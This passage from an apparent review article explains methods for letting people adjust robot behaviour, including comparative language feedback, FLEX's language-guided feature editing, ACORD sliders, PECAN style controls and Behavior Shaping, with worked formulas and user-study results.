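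In that framework, a higher weight produced a higher score in 79% to 85% of pairs of settings, compared with 92% to 94% in a second framework. The robot fell in about 8% of attempts in the first and under 0.4% in the second, so reliability depends heavily on the rest of the system.

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator of a real four-legged robot choose how much to prioritise following commands, stability and energy efficiency. Compared with balanced priorities, the right setting cut energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the largest tilt of the body by up to 59.0%. The method keeps the rewards for a workable gait fixed, so no choice of priorities can switch them off.

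These three systems do without human labels, but only for properties that an engineer can define. The penalty on foot speed written for Sony's robot dog could become an adjustable style in such a system, but humanness would first need a scorer trained on people's judgements.

*Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies an adjustable style to a real humanoid robot. The robot attempted 25 trials at each of five style intensities and completed 120 of the 125 without falling or losing control. The trials show that it can perform the movements safely, but they did not test whether people could rank the five intensities.

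Large general-purpose robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into actions, offer a way to adjust speed without collecting new labels. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) leaves such a model unchanged and adds a small component that detects words about speed from the model's internal representations and scales the robot's movements to match. On a set of manipulation tasks, this raised the success rate for matching the requested tempo from 52.6% to 89.7%.

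*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes a more direct attempt. While a model controlled a real robot arm, researchers altered the parts of the model associated with words such as "slow" and "fast". The "slow" change produced the slowest movements, but the "fast" change made little difference, possibly because the arm was already moving at about the model's normal speed.

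## Comparative language: telling a robot arm to move faster or keep farther away

Guan and colleagues used a simulated user to test attribute feedback against comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with real people, asking each of ten participants to teach a robot arm both by choosing between clips and by typing phrases such as "move faster". They call such phrases comparative language, because each one compares what the person wants with what the robot has just done. AlignDiff matches such a phrase to a prepared list and changes one attribute, whereas Yang and colleagues' system represents phrases and clips in the same mathematical space.

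### Clips and phrases in one space

A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, or vector, $\phi$. A language model called T5 turns each phrase $l$ into a vector $\psi_l$ of the same length. The two networks train on pairs of clips, each with a phrase that describes a difference between them. If the arm moves faster in clip B than in clip A, the phrase might be "move faster", whether or not anybody prefers clip B. Training minimises

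$$-\log\sigma\big(\psi_l^\top(\phi^B-\phi^A)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. This loss is small when the step from A to B points in the same direction as the phrase. A second term keeps clip vectors no longer than 1 and phrase vectors close to a length of 1.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, speed and distance from a hot pan. "Move faster" is $(1,0)$ and "move farther from the pan" is $(0,1)$. A clip at $(0.5,-0.2)$ is fairly quick but passes close to the pan. Adding the second phrase's vector gives $(0.5,0.8)$, a motion that is just as fast but stays much farther from the pan. The real space has many more dimensions, and none of them has to match a property that people can name.

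The new point represents an imaginary clip, since there may be no recording there. "Move faster" would lead to $(1.5,-0.2)$, a longer vector than training allows for any clip. A phrase therefore mainly supplies a direction. All phrase vectors have about the same length, so their length can't distinguish "slightly faster" from "much faster".

### Improving one clip in rounds

The simplest use of this space is to improve a clip step by step. The user watches a clip with vector $\phi^0$ and gives a phrase. The system then shows the clip $\phi'$ with the highest value of

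$$\frac{\psi_l^\top(\phi'-\phi^0)}{\lVert\phi'\rVert\,\lVert\phi^0\rVert}.$$

Yang and colleagues searched a fixed set of recordings, which is much faster than training the robot to produce a new movement.

This method can go round in circles. Suppose there are four recordings, and the user cares equally about speed and distance:

| Clip | Speed | Distance from pan | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
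| Starting clip | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The user asks the robot to move farther from the pan. The careful clip scores 2.06 on the formula and the balanced clip 1.51, so the system shows the careful one. The user then asks for more speed, and the system shows the quick clip, which scores 0.69 to the balanced clip's 0.48. The quick clip passes too close to the pan, so the user asks for more distance again. The careful clip wins by 0.86 to 0.58, and the system shows it again. The system will never show the balanced clip, because it discards each request after acting on it.

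In 100 simulations of 15 rounds each, the clips improved but did not reach the best available level. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to loops of this kind.

### Learning a reward from every answer

The system can avoid these loops by learning a reward from all the user's answers together. It treats each answer as a comparison in which the imaginary clip beats the one the user saw:

$$P(\hat\tau\succ\tau)=\frac{\exp r(\phi+\psi_l)}{\exp r(\phi+\psi_l)+\exp r(\phi)}.$$

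In the example, the user's requests show that the user values both speed and distance. A weighted sum of the two would rank the balanced clip first if distance had between a quarter and three times the weight of speed.

Yang and colleagues also learn from the user's choice of phrase. A user who says "farther from the pan" could have said "faster", so they infer that extra distance would probably have improved the clip more than extra speed. The system draws other phrases from a stored collection, adds each to the clip's vector, and trains the reward to score the requested change above these alternatives.

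For the starting clip, the requested change leads to $(0.5,0.8)$ and "faster" would have led to $(1.5,-0.2)$. A reward that weights speed and distance equally scores both at 1.3, so it gives the user's choice a probability of 0.5. If distance counts twice as much as speed, the scores are 2.1 and 1.1 and the probability rises to 0.73, so training shifts weight towards distance.

The answer works much like a reply to a feature query, except that the user chooses which property to mention. The inference is also more cautious than in the swapping method of Peng and colleagues, because speed can still matter to a user who didn't mention it.

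However, the most important change depends on the clip. The same user asks for more distance when the arm is near the pan and more speed when the arm is slow. If the reward were a simple weighted sum, these two answers would pull the weights in opposite directions, because the clip's position cancels out of the calculation. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, which could learn that extra distance is worth less when the arm is already far from the pan.

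### Tests with simulated users

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated arms, one lifting a cube and the other pressing a button. On clips and sentences not used in training, the phrase vector pointed the right way 84.9% of the time for the cube and 82.9% for the button. Accuracy fell to 76% and 73% when they trained only the clip network and left T5 unchanged, so adapting the language model to these arms' movements helped.

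Simulated users taught the reward faster with phrases than with comparisons. The system also learned better when it drew inferences from both the requested change and the phrases the user didn't choose than when it used either alone.

These simulated users suited the method very well. The program had access to each user's ideal clip and tended to mention the property whose correction would add the most reward, as the second inference assumes. A person might instead mention whatever is easiest to notice or put into words.

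Many of the same researchers found a more surprising problem with comparisons in a follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The reward learned from comparisons kept getting better at predicting simulated users' choices between clips, but the clip it ranked highest got worse. A robot would try to behave like that clip, however well the reward sorts the others.

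### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

In the study with real people, a spoon hung on a wall above a pan on a stove. Participants had to teach the arm to fetch the spoon at whatever speed they liked, without passing over the pan. Each person answered 20 queries with each method, and half started with comparisons. A language query showed one clip, and a comparison showed two. After every five answers, participants rated the recording that the learned reward ranked highest.

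Language did better than comparisons on most measures. Its average score was 23.9% higher in the survey, which asked about qualities such as trust and how quickly the robot adapted. Yang and colleagues also found that language had a significantly larger area under the rating curve (p < 0.05), a measure that gives credit for good clips early on as well as at the end. Nine of the ten people found language time-efficient, against one for comparisons, and eight found it adaptable, against three. Each language answer took 11.3% less time on average, including typing.

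Some findings favoured comparisons. Eight people called them convenient, while six called language convenient. Choosing a clip takes one decision, whereas giving a phrase means working out what is wrong and how to say it.

The ratings for language also fell between the fifth and tenth answers, although more feedback should have improved them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early ratings may have been high by chance, or that people may have been more lenient when they had watched only five clips. The area under the curve includes this early peak, so either explanation would make the significant result a little less convincing.

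Response times varied more from clip to clip when people used language, probably in part because their comments differed in length. In the kitchen study by Shankar and colleagues, free comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

Participants also had an easier task than someone teaching a robot at home would. The system had learned about speed, distance from the pan and skill at picking up the spoon, and the written instructions gave participants an example phrase for each. We therefore can't tell how often people would use words the system understands without prompting. The participants were also young, with an average age of about 24, and rated their experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5.

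The system chose from 32 recordings, so the arm did not learn any new movements. With so few recordings, neither kind of answer was the quickest way to find a good one. Twenty comparisons meant watching 40 clips, whereas a participant could have watched all 32 recordings once and picked a favourite. The study is still useful for comparing how much the system learns from each kind of answer.

In a separate test of the round-by-round method, people could give as many as ten phrases, stopping when they were satisfied. The distribution of the number of rounds had two peaks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the collection of 32 recordings was too small to include what some people wanted.

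### How much time language saves

Language feedback halved the number of clips people had to watch, but cut the time per answer by only 11.3%. Suppose a clip lasts 10 seconds and choosing between two takes another 3. A comparison then takes 23 seconds, and a language answer that is 11.3% faster takes about 20. The person would spend 10 of those seconds watching one clip and about 10 thinking and typing. That is about 7 seconds longer than choosing takes, which uses up most of the 10 seconds saved by skipping the second clip. Speaking the phrase might be faster.

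At the measured rate, giving 20 phrases takes about as long as making 18 comparisons. On Guan and colleagues' walking robot, the same saving on each of 85 answers would save the owner about as much time as ten comparisons take. Language can therefore save a lot of time only if people need to give far fewer answers.

Erdem Bıyık, who worked on the study, describes the method in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* as "almost 2× faster in wall-clock time" than comparisons, because users watch only one clip. But the measured saving makes each answer only 1.13 times as fast as a comparison. To reach the same result in half the time, people would also need to give about 44% fewer answers. The user study did not directly test whether they could, because it fixed the number of answers at 20 for both methods.

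A reduction of that size is plausible. Three properties with two directions each give six possible requests, so an answer could carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison. The formulas also suggest that both methods learned a reward over the same clip vectors. If so, the study is close to the control that Guan and colleagues' test lacked, because it changes the type of answer but keeps the learned space the same. Language did better, but the results don't suggest a 23-fold advantage. This fits the earlier estimate that most of the saving on the walking robot came from what the system had learned beforehand.

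In Shankar and colleagues' kitchen study, language saved much more time because one set of comments replaced many questions. A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the user. The participants and three occupational therapists approved of most of the resulting settings. Nobody tested whether comparisons would have led to better settings, partly because the participants were too tired to finish the comparisons.

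### Choosing which clip to show

Yang and colleagues picked clips at random, so the system probably learned little from some answers. Hirota and colleagues instead choose the clip for which the user's answer should reveal the most about their reward. To do this, they must predict what the user will say. They assume that a user is more likely to say a phrase the better it points from the current clip towards the user's ideal.

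Suppose the system can't tell whether a user's ideal is fast and fairly close to the pan, at $(0.9,0.1)$, or slow and far away, at $(0.1,0.9)$. If it shows a clip at $(0.1,0.1)$, the first kind of user will ask for more speed and the second for more distance, so the system will learn from the answer which ideal the user has. A clip at $(0.1,-0.8)$ is less useful because the arm passes so close to the pan that both kinds of user might ask for more distance.

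In simulation, the system learned the reward faster from clips chosen this way than from random ones. Hirota and colleagues then tested the method on the real arm with another ten people. Survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random clips, but the ratings of the chosen clips were not significantly better. With 20 questions and only 32 recordings, the two methods must have shown many of the same clips.

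Comparisons did not get the same help in these experiments, because the clips were always chosen at random. This is a fair way to compare the two types of answer in the first study, but it doesn't show how language would do against well-chosen comparisons. Bıyık writes that choosing comparisons for their expected information made learning ten times as data-efficient as the earlier methods he tested against. Merker and colleagues have since made comparisons even more informative by telling people which feature to focus on. Language may therefore have a smaller lead over the best comparison methods, or none.

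### Adding words to comparisons

Two methods from 2026 combine language with comparisons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue that language alone is often too vague and a choice alone can mislead. In their example, a robot must pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the reward model may learn to prefer red. A user who adds "because it picks up the large box" makes it clear that the choice was based on size.

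The system splits each clip's vector into one part along the stated reason and another at right angles to it. If the reason is distance from the pan, $(0,1)$, a clip at $(0.5,-0.2)$ splits into $(0,-0.2)$ and $(0.5,0)$. Training then makes the first part account for the person's choice. A strict version also pushes the second parts of the two clips towards equal rewards, which is wrong if the person had a second, unstated reason. A looser version only encourages the stated reason to outweigh the rest. In simulated tests that included swapping object colours after training, the rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from competing methods.

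In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and say which of two clips is better on each. This makes it easier to judge a pair in which one clip is faster and the other safer. The method beat approaches based on overall preferences or simple success labels by 38 percentage points across six tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table. This improvement in the robot's performance doesn't imply less work for people, because judging a pair on four qualities takes four answers instead of one.

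Torne and colleagues also keep the qualities separate when training the policy, so a user can later ask for a different balance between them without retraining the robot. Hirota and colleagues instead merge all feedback into a single reward.

### What the builder has to supply

Before anyone could type "move faster" to the real arm, Yang and colleagues had to collect 321 recordings that varied in speed, success and distance from the pan. They used 192 of these for training, enough to form 18,336 pairs. To describe the differences, they used GPT-3.5 to expand a short list of phrases to 496.

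A program measured the three properties and attached a suitable sentence to each pair, so people did not have to write the descriptions. Labelling this way takes little human effort when the builder can write a formula for every property. The training method doesn't need formulas, but for a property like "humanness", people would have to describe the pairs, much as AlignDiff's crowd workers did.

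Yang and colleagues say that their model is limited to feedback about objects in its training data. If a user says "keep away from the glass" to an arm that has only learned about a pan, T5 will still produce a vector for the sentence. But the system has never learned which movements take the arm farther from a glass, so the vector may point in the wrong direction.

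## FLEX: adding a concept the robot lacks

Any fixed list of attributes will eventually lack something the user cares about, as when an arm has learned about a pan but not about a glass. Asking more questions can't fix this, and Guan and colleagues' attempt to have a network discover attributes by itself failed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, October 2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets the user change the list by typing a sentence. In one example, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee past a laptop, but none of the features in its reward measures how close the cup comes to the laptop.

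A robot that lacks a relevant concept may learn something false. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of a robot arm that knows only one feature, its distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, it can only interpret the push as information about that distance, so it learns unintended weights and starts to oscillate. The researchers had the robot learn less from corrections that its features explain badly. This reduces the unintended learning, but the robot still doesn't learn to hold the mug upright.

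*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for people to teach the missing feature by guiding the robot's arm. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance seems safe. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, so any two points form a comparison, and a path of 39 points provides 741. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features this way in a simulator, using ten paths for each. The learned features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones.

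A guided movement can still be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the arm's motion fixed and move the laptop instead. One of their models learned from these edits that the laptop was what mattered, but none learned this from guided movements. In FLEX, the user can write "laptop" instead.

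### Three ways to edit the list

The user watches the robot's movement and types a correction, such as "Don't spill on my laptop". A language model can then make three kinds of edit:

1. It adds a feature if the existing ones can't explain the correction. Here it would propose closeness to the laptop and write a short Python function to compute it.
2. It generalises a feature that is too narrow. It first writes down the purpose of the correction, perhaps that spilled coffee would damage the device. It then looks for an object property that fits this purpose, and may widen "laptop" to "electronic".
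3. It masks features that the reward doesn't need, judging each one separately.

The order matters because the model can't widen a laptop feature before it has added one. Masking is most useful at the end, when the model can check the whole list, including anything it has just added by mistake. The model also receives the original instruction and all earlier corrections. Without them, it might discard a feature for keeping the cup upright because the latest sentence was about a phone.

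Lee and colleagues give the model a sample function to imitate. With $n$ matching objects, it computes

$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \max(0,\;0.4-d_{i,t}),$$

where $d_{i,t}$ is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and object $i$ at step $t$. If the hand passes a single laptop at distances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the feature is $0+0.1+0.3=0.4$.

### Why the robot still needs demonstrations

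The robot can't work out from "Don't spill on my laptop" how long a detour is worth making. FLEX therefore learns the weights from demonstrations, recordings of somebody doing the task well. The usual method assumes that the probability of a person demonstrating a trajectory is proportional to $\exp(w^\top\phi(\tau))$.

Suppose the direct route has a length of 1.0 and a laptop feature of 0.4, a detour has a length of 1.2 and a laptop feature of 0, and the weight on length is −5. If the weight on the laptop is also −5, the routes score −7 and −6, and a person would demonstrate the detour with probability 0.73. If the laptop weight is −10, the probability is 0.95. Seeing the detour therefore shifts the robot's estimate towards the heavier weight.

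In tests of ALGAE, the method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, demonstrations worked best when the list of features was short and accurate. ALGAE can only add features. It shows a language model the person's demonstration and the robot's current best attempt, adds one feature that might explain the difference, relearns the weights, and repeats. On four simulated arm tasks with new goal positions, it scored 0.74 on average, where 1 is the best possible result. When the language model listed all the features at once, the score was 0.54 with weights learned from demonstrations and 0.59 with weights the language model guessed. A long list full of irrelevant features seems to cancel the benefit of demonstrations.

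People's demonstrations can also leave a weight unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Their new demonstrations slightly improved the learned reward when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, but made it slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, even though participants knew all four goals.

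Because FLEX separates features from weights, it ignores the amount in a correction like "Stay even further away from the laptop". RBA and AlignDiff were designed to handle this kind of request, such as "softer". FLEX can give a robot a new concept, but it needs additional demonstrations to learn that the user wants more of it.

The ignored information can be valuable. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned sentences such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into brief adjustments to a fixed policy's actions. After they moved the base of a real arm, these corrections raised the number of times it successfully picked and placed a familiar object from 10 out of 30 attempts to all 30, in each of two conditions. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves.

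### Seven faulty lists

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX on a simulated robot crossing a nine-by-nine grid. In their kitchen example, the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The robot might have no stove feature, a stove feature that is too narrow because it should cover all heat sources, or an irrelevant fridge feature. These three faults, alone and in every combination, make seven scenarios.

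The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. One has a language model list every feature it can and then mask the irrelevant ones. The other uses a single unstructured prompt to write a new list after each correction. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Masking an exhaustive list | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
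| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In the three scenarios that could be solved without generalising, FLEX tied with ALGAE on adding, tied with the exhaustive list on masking, and beat the single prompt by only 0.01 when the task required both. But no competitor did well on all three. In the four scenarios that required generalising, the best competing scores were between 0.72 and 0.83.

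This advantage depends on what the researchers decided the correction meant. The "mask" and "mask and generalise" scenarios start with the same features and use the same sentence, but the correct list has "stove" in one and the broader "heat source" in the other. The robot can't tell which is right from the words alone, so it has to rely on the scene and on common sense.

Lee and colleagues also tested each operation separately in 105 trials. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of them, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain an error. The high scores in the table suggest that many errors don't affect the robot's route, or that a later step repairs them.

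### Five corrections in a row

The second experiment used a simulated arm and five successive corrections, with the objects changing each time. In the coffee task, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The user sees only a bowl and mistakenly asks the robot to go near it.
2. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it.
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so one feature pulls the robot towards the bowl while the other pushes it away from the laptop. The user tells it to ignore the bowl.
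4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The user says not to spill on the phone either.

At the fourth stage, the robot behaves correctly for the wrong reason. It may have no concept of phones, but the user can't discover this until the laptop is gone from the scene. A user who judges only the behaviour they see would stop correcting the robot too early.

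In the other two tasks, the arm had to keep a lit candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. After each correction, the researchers tested the updated list on all five stages. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods needed more corrections and then got worse, because they collected irrelevant features and fitted their lists too closely to the latest scene.

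This result suggests FLEX often widened "laptop" to "electronic" before anyone mentioned a phone. That saves the user a correction if they want the robot to avoid all electronics.

### Twelve people with their own wording

Lee and colleagues then asked 12 people, five of them new to robots, to type corrections in their own words. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the exhaustive-list method, each on a different task. The screen showed the robot's current movement next to a goal movement, and participants tried to make the two match. They gave five corrections with each method.

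Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour alone. Between FLEX and the exhaustive list, only the difference in understanding intent was clearly significant.

The researchers fixed the number of corrections at five, so they did not measure how many corrections people needed before they were satisfied. The closest measure was ease of use, for which people rated whether the robot "required minimal corrections" or whether they had to keep correcting it. FLEX had the highest average rating, but the difference was not significant.

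In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations that experts had given on a real robot arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, which is good evidence that it can handle people's imprecise wording. The test is less informative about the total effort, because experts supplied the demonstrations and the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Nobody taught the same tasks by choosing between clips, so we can't calculate how many comparisons a typed correction replaces.

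### Wrong code and wrong scope

A generated function can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. The sample function averages over all matching objects. If someone adds a phone at the far end of the table and the hand passes the laptop exactly as before, the feature falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so passing over the laptop would count half as much. An owner who saw only the name "distance to electronics" would have no reason to suspect this.

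Generalising can also pick the wrong property. FLEX can only use properties that somebody has listed for each object. In the coffee scene, the laptop and the phone are both "metal" and "electronic". Widening the feature to "metal" instead of "electronic" would give the same behaviour in that scene, but the robot would later avoid a spoon too.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) shows that the scope of a person's intent affects which new objects fit it. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want art supplies, which include modelling clay, or painting supplies, which don't. The system infers the intent by comparing demonstrations with other behaviour, and it judged new objects better than methods based on similar names or appearances. But Amin et al. warn that language models may vary unpredictably in how broadly they interpret an intent.

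Vague wording makes masking riskier too. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose which parts of a robot's state mattered for an instruction, and masked the rest. With clear instructions, the model kept every relevant part, but about a fifth of what it kept was irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", it dropped 9% of the relevant parts, and nearly half of what it kept was irrelevant. Deleting the masked parts worked poorly when the masks contained mistakes. Training the reward to depend less on those parts was more reliable.

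Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX's reliance on common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. An owner might worry more about an old notebook than about a waterproof phone, and no list of object properties would reveal this. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model query the person when it is uncertain what matters. The person would have to answer another question, and this would help with the notebook only if the model detected its own uncertainty.

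Tacit qualities are harder to add. Lee and colleagues limit FLEX to slow handling of rigid objects, where the important features are easy to put into words. A language model might be able to write a function for "softer" if the robot's state includes the speed of its feet, like the penalty used for Sony's robot dog. For "natural", it would probably use proxies that animators have already tried, such as symmetry. Guiding the robot by hand may not help either, since Bobu and colleagues concede that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. An owner who wants a natural walk would probably still need a scorer trained on people's judgements of clips, like AlignDiff's scorer for humanness.

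## ACORD and Behavior Shaping: non-experts adjusting behaviour directly

If a robot's policy already has a setting for speed or softness, its owner could move a slider and watch the result, without judging pairs of clips or writing phrases for the system to interpret. Researchers have given such controls to people with little experience of robots or machine learning, in tasks from painting to driving. Some researchers counted how many tries people needed.

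### How ACORD trains a slider

*Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ACORD, in which the robot completes its task on its own while the user adjusts how it does so. The builder picks measurable features of the robot's state, such as its speed, and gives each a slider $k$ from 0 to 1. The policy takes the slider positions as part of its input, so it can respond to a change mid-task without retraining.

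The builder doesn't have to decide what speed each position stands for. During training, a program sets the sliders at random, and a separate network, the discriminator, guesses each position from the feature it controls. The policy earns more reward when the guesses are close:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log\big|W_i(s_i)-k_i\big|,$$

where $m$ is the number of sliders, $s_i$ is the measured feature and $W_i(s_i)$ is the discriminator's guess. Suppose the speed slider is at 0.8. If the robot's speed leads the discriminator to guess 0.7, the reward is $-\ln 0.1\approx2.3$. A guess of 0.3 brings only 0.7. A robot that always moved at one speed would give the discriminator no clue, so the policy learns a different speed for each position. The approach comes from research on diversity, in which agents learn many ways of behaving.

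The discriminator could also keep its error low by always guessing 0.5, which would give a mean squared error of only 1/12. To discourage this, Sheidlower and colleagues add a penalty of one divided by the range of its guesses. The penalty is 1 if the guesses span the whole slider and 10 if they span a tenth of it.

The robot earns this reward only while it makes progress. It receives a fixed penalty for any step that doesn't bring it closer to finishing, and a larger one for a failure such as a fall. This discourages the policy from matching a slider when doing so would hurt its performance on the task.

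The researchers first tried ACORD on a simulated two-legged walker with sliders for speed and body angle. The walker's behaviour changed predictably with both sliders, and it avoided falling about 94% of the time. That is good enough for a proof of concept, but not reliable enough for a household robot.

### Painting hearts and houses

For the study with people, a robot arm traced the outlines of a house and a heart with a paintbrush. Participants could change the height of the brush, which made the strokes wider or thinner, and its angle. Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 24 people and analysed the answers of 23, leaving out one who had ignored the robot. Everyone tried three tools:

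- With ACORD, they moved two sliders on a screen while the robot painted.
- With shared autonomy, they steered the brush's height and angle with a handheld controller, while a program guessed which of six preset styles they wanted and helped them towards it.
- With full autonomy, they chose one of the six styles from example pictures and could not change it once the robot had started.

Most people (82%) agreed that ACORD gave them control over the robot, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for full autonomy. Most (83%) also preferred ACORD to full autonomy. There was only weak evidence that people felt more in control with ACORD than with shared autonomy, though some called the handheld controller "too sensitive".

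The methods ranked differently depending on the measure of task success. ACORD and shared autonomy covered more of the outline with paint than full autonomy did, probably because the bristles dragged and left the autonomous paintings slightly off the line. People with a control could correct for this. When the researchers shifted and rotated each painting to best fit the outline, full autonomy traced the shapes most accurately, followed by ACORD and then shared autonomy.

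Participants rated choosing a preset as far less mentally demanding than using either of the other tools, but they still preferred the sliders. This may be partly because painting is fun and people like to express themselves. Somebody who wants a quiet robot at night might prefer to pick "quiet" from a list. The participants had no target to reach, so the study doesn't show how many adjustments people need to get what they want.

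### Clicking on a style or comparing two

Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024), in *PECAN*, did set targets, and they tested direct control against comparisons. PECAN learns its controls from recorded demonstrations. For a simulated car, the researchers supplied 24 demonstrations, including the extremes of speed and following distance, and labelled which extremes shared a style across tasks. A neural network then placed the extremes at the corners of a square and the other styles in between. The user clicks a point in the square, and the car drives in that style both on the highway and at an intersection.

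Ten people tried to match a randomly chosen driving style to within 15 kilometres per hour and 5 feet of following distance. On average, they needed 6.1 clicks on the square, or 7.2 answers with a system that chose informative comparisons, but the difference was not significant. The square's axes had no labels, so people first had to find out which direction meant "faster". In a follow-up, ten new people practised each method for ten minutes before starting. They needed only 2.1 clicks per target, compared with 3.9 comparisons, and nine of them preferred clicking.

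The follow-up comes close to the control experiment that the test of Relative Behavioral Attributes lacked, because the follow-up's comparison system already had style defined as speed and following distance. Direct control still needed a little over half as many answers as comparison, a much smaller saving than the 23-fold one on the walking robot. The tasks differ, but the result fits the estimate that most of the walking robot's saving came from earlier learning.

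Direct control saves more viewing than the number of answers suggests. Each comparison showed two drives, followed by a third with the system's updated guess. At that rate, 3.9 comparisons would mean watching about 12 drives, while 2.1 clicks mean watching about two. The comparison system also took longer to respond. Because the follow-up stopped people after ten attempts, its average may leave out further comparisons that some of them would have needed.

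Some people in the first group preferred comparisons because they could "just observe and then decide". Others found that both options could be wrong. One participant was offered a choice between faster with more distance and slower with less, but needed to change speed and distance in opposite directions. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest direct control for people who often change a robot's style, and comparisons for those who want to set it once.

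A slider also has to mean the same thing in every task. In another study, 14 people used a slider to set how far a robot arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. With a competing method, the same slider position could produce different distances in different tasks. People needed significantly more attempts to get the pouring right with that method, because they could not preview the pouring and had to rely on what they had learned from the plate and the cup.

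### When there are more controls

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people four controls for a motorised hip exoskeleton. Each person wore it on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust when it pushed and pulled on their legs. They took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, typically after trying about 30 settings.

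Walking with the chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors providing no assistance. Timing changes of up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved, so people didn't need to find one exact setting. Preferred settings varied widely between people, which is a good reason to let users choose.

The interface allowed people to change several settings at once, but they changed one at a time in 97.5% of cases. This matters for RBA-Global because its simulated user could ask for "softer" and "smaller steps" in the same answer. With ten bands for each attribute, a perfect search needs at most four clips if the owner adjusts both attributes together, but up to seven if they finish one before starting the other.

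Owners who don't want to learn what a slider does could let a language model move it. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a style scale on which the distance between two positions is proportional to how much the robot's movements differ. This addresses a complaint from PECAN's users, who could tell which way to move but not how far. The language model is given the current position and a label for each end of the scale, such as "gentle" and "firm". When somebody asks for "a bit more pressure than before", it picks a new position. AlignDiff's fixed rule always moved halfway towards the end of the scale, but a language model can choose a smaller step. Robledo and colleagues report that this matched people's requests more precisely, and with fewer labels, than policies that take language directly.

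### Behavior Shaping: choosing how a teammate behaves

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied a game with a score, whereas painting and driving styles are largely matters of taste. The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which a person and an AI agent each control a chef in the same kitchen. The two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Both earn a point for every dish.

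Their method, Behavior Shaping, adds a reward for each of three things the agent might do itself:

$$r'_t=r_t+\omega_1 d_t+\omega_2 o_t+\omega_3 p_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward, and $d_t$, $o_t$ and $p_t$ equal 1 when the agent delivers a dish, adds an onion or plates a soup, and 0 otherwise. Each training game starts with weights $\omega$ drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The policy receives these weights as input, so it learns to play under many combinations of them.

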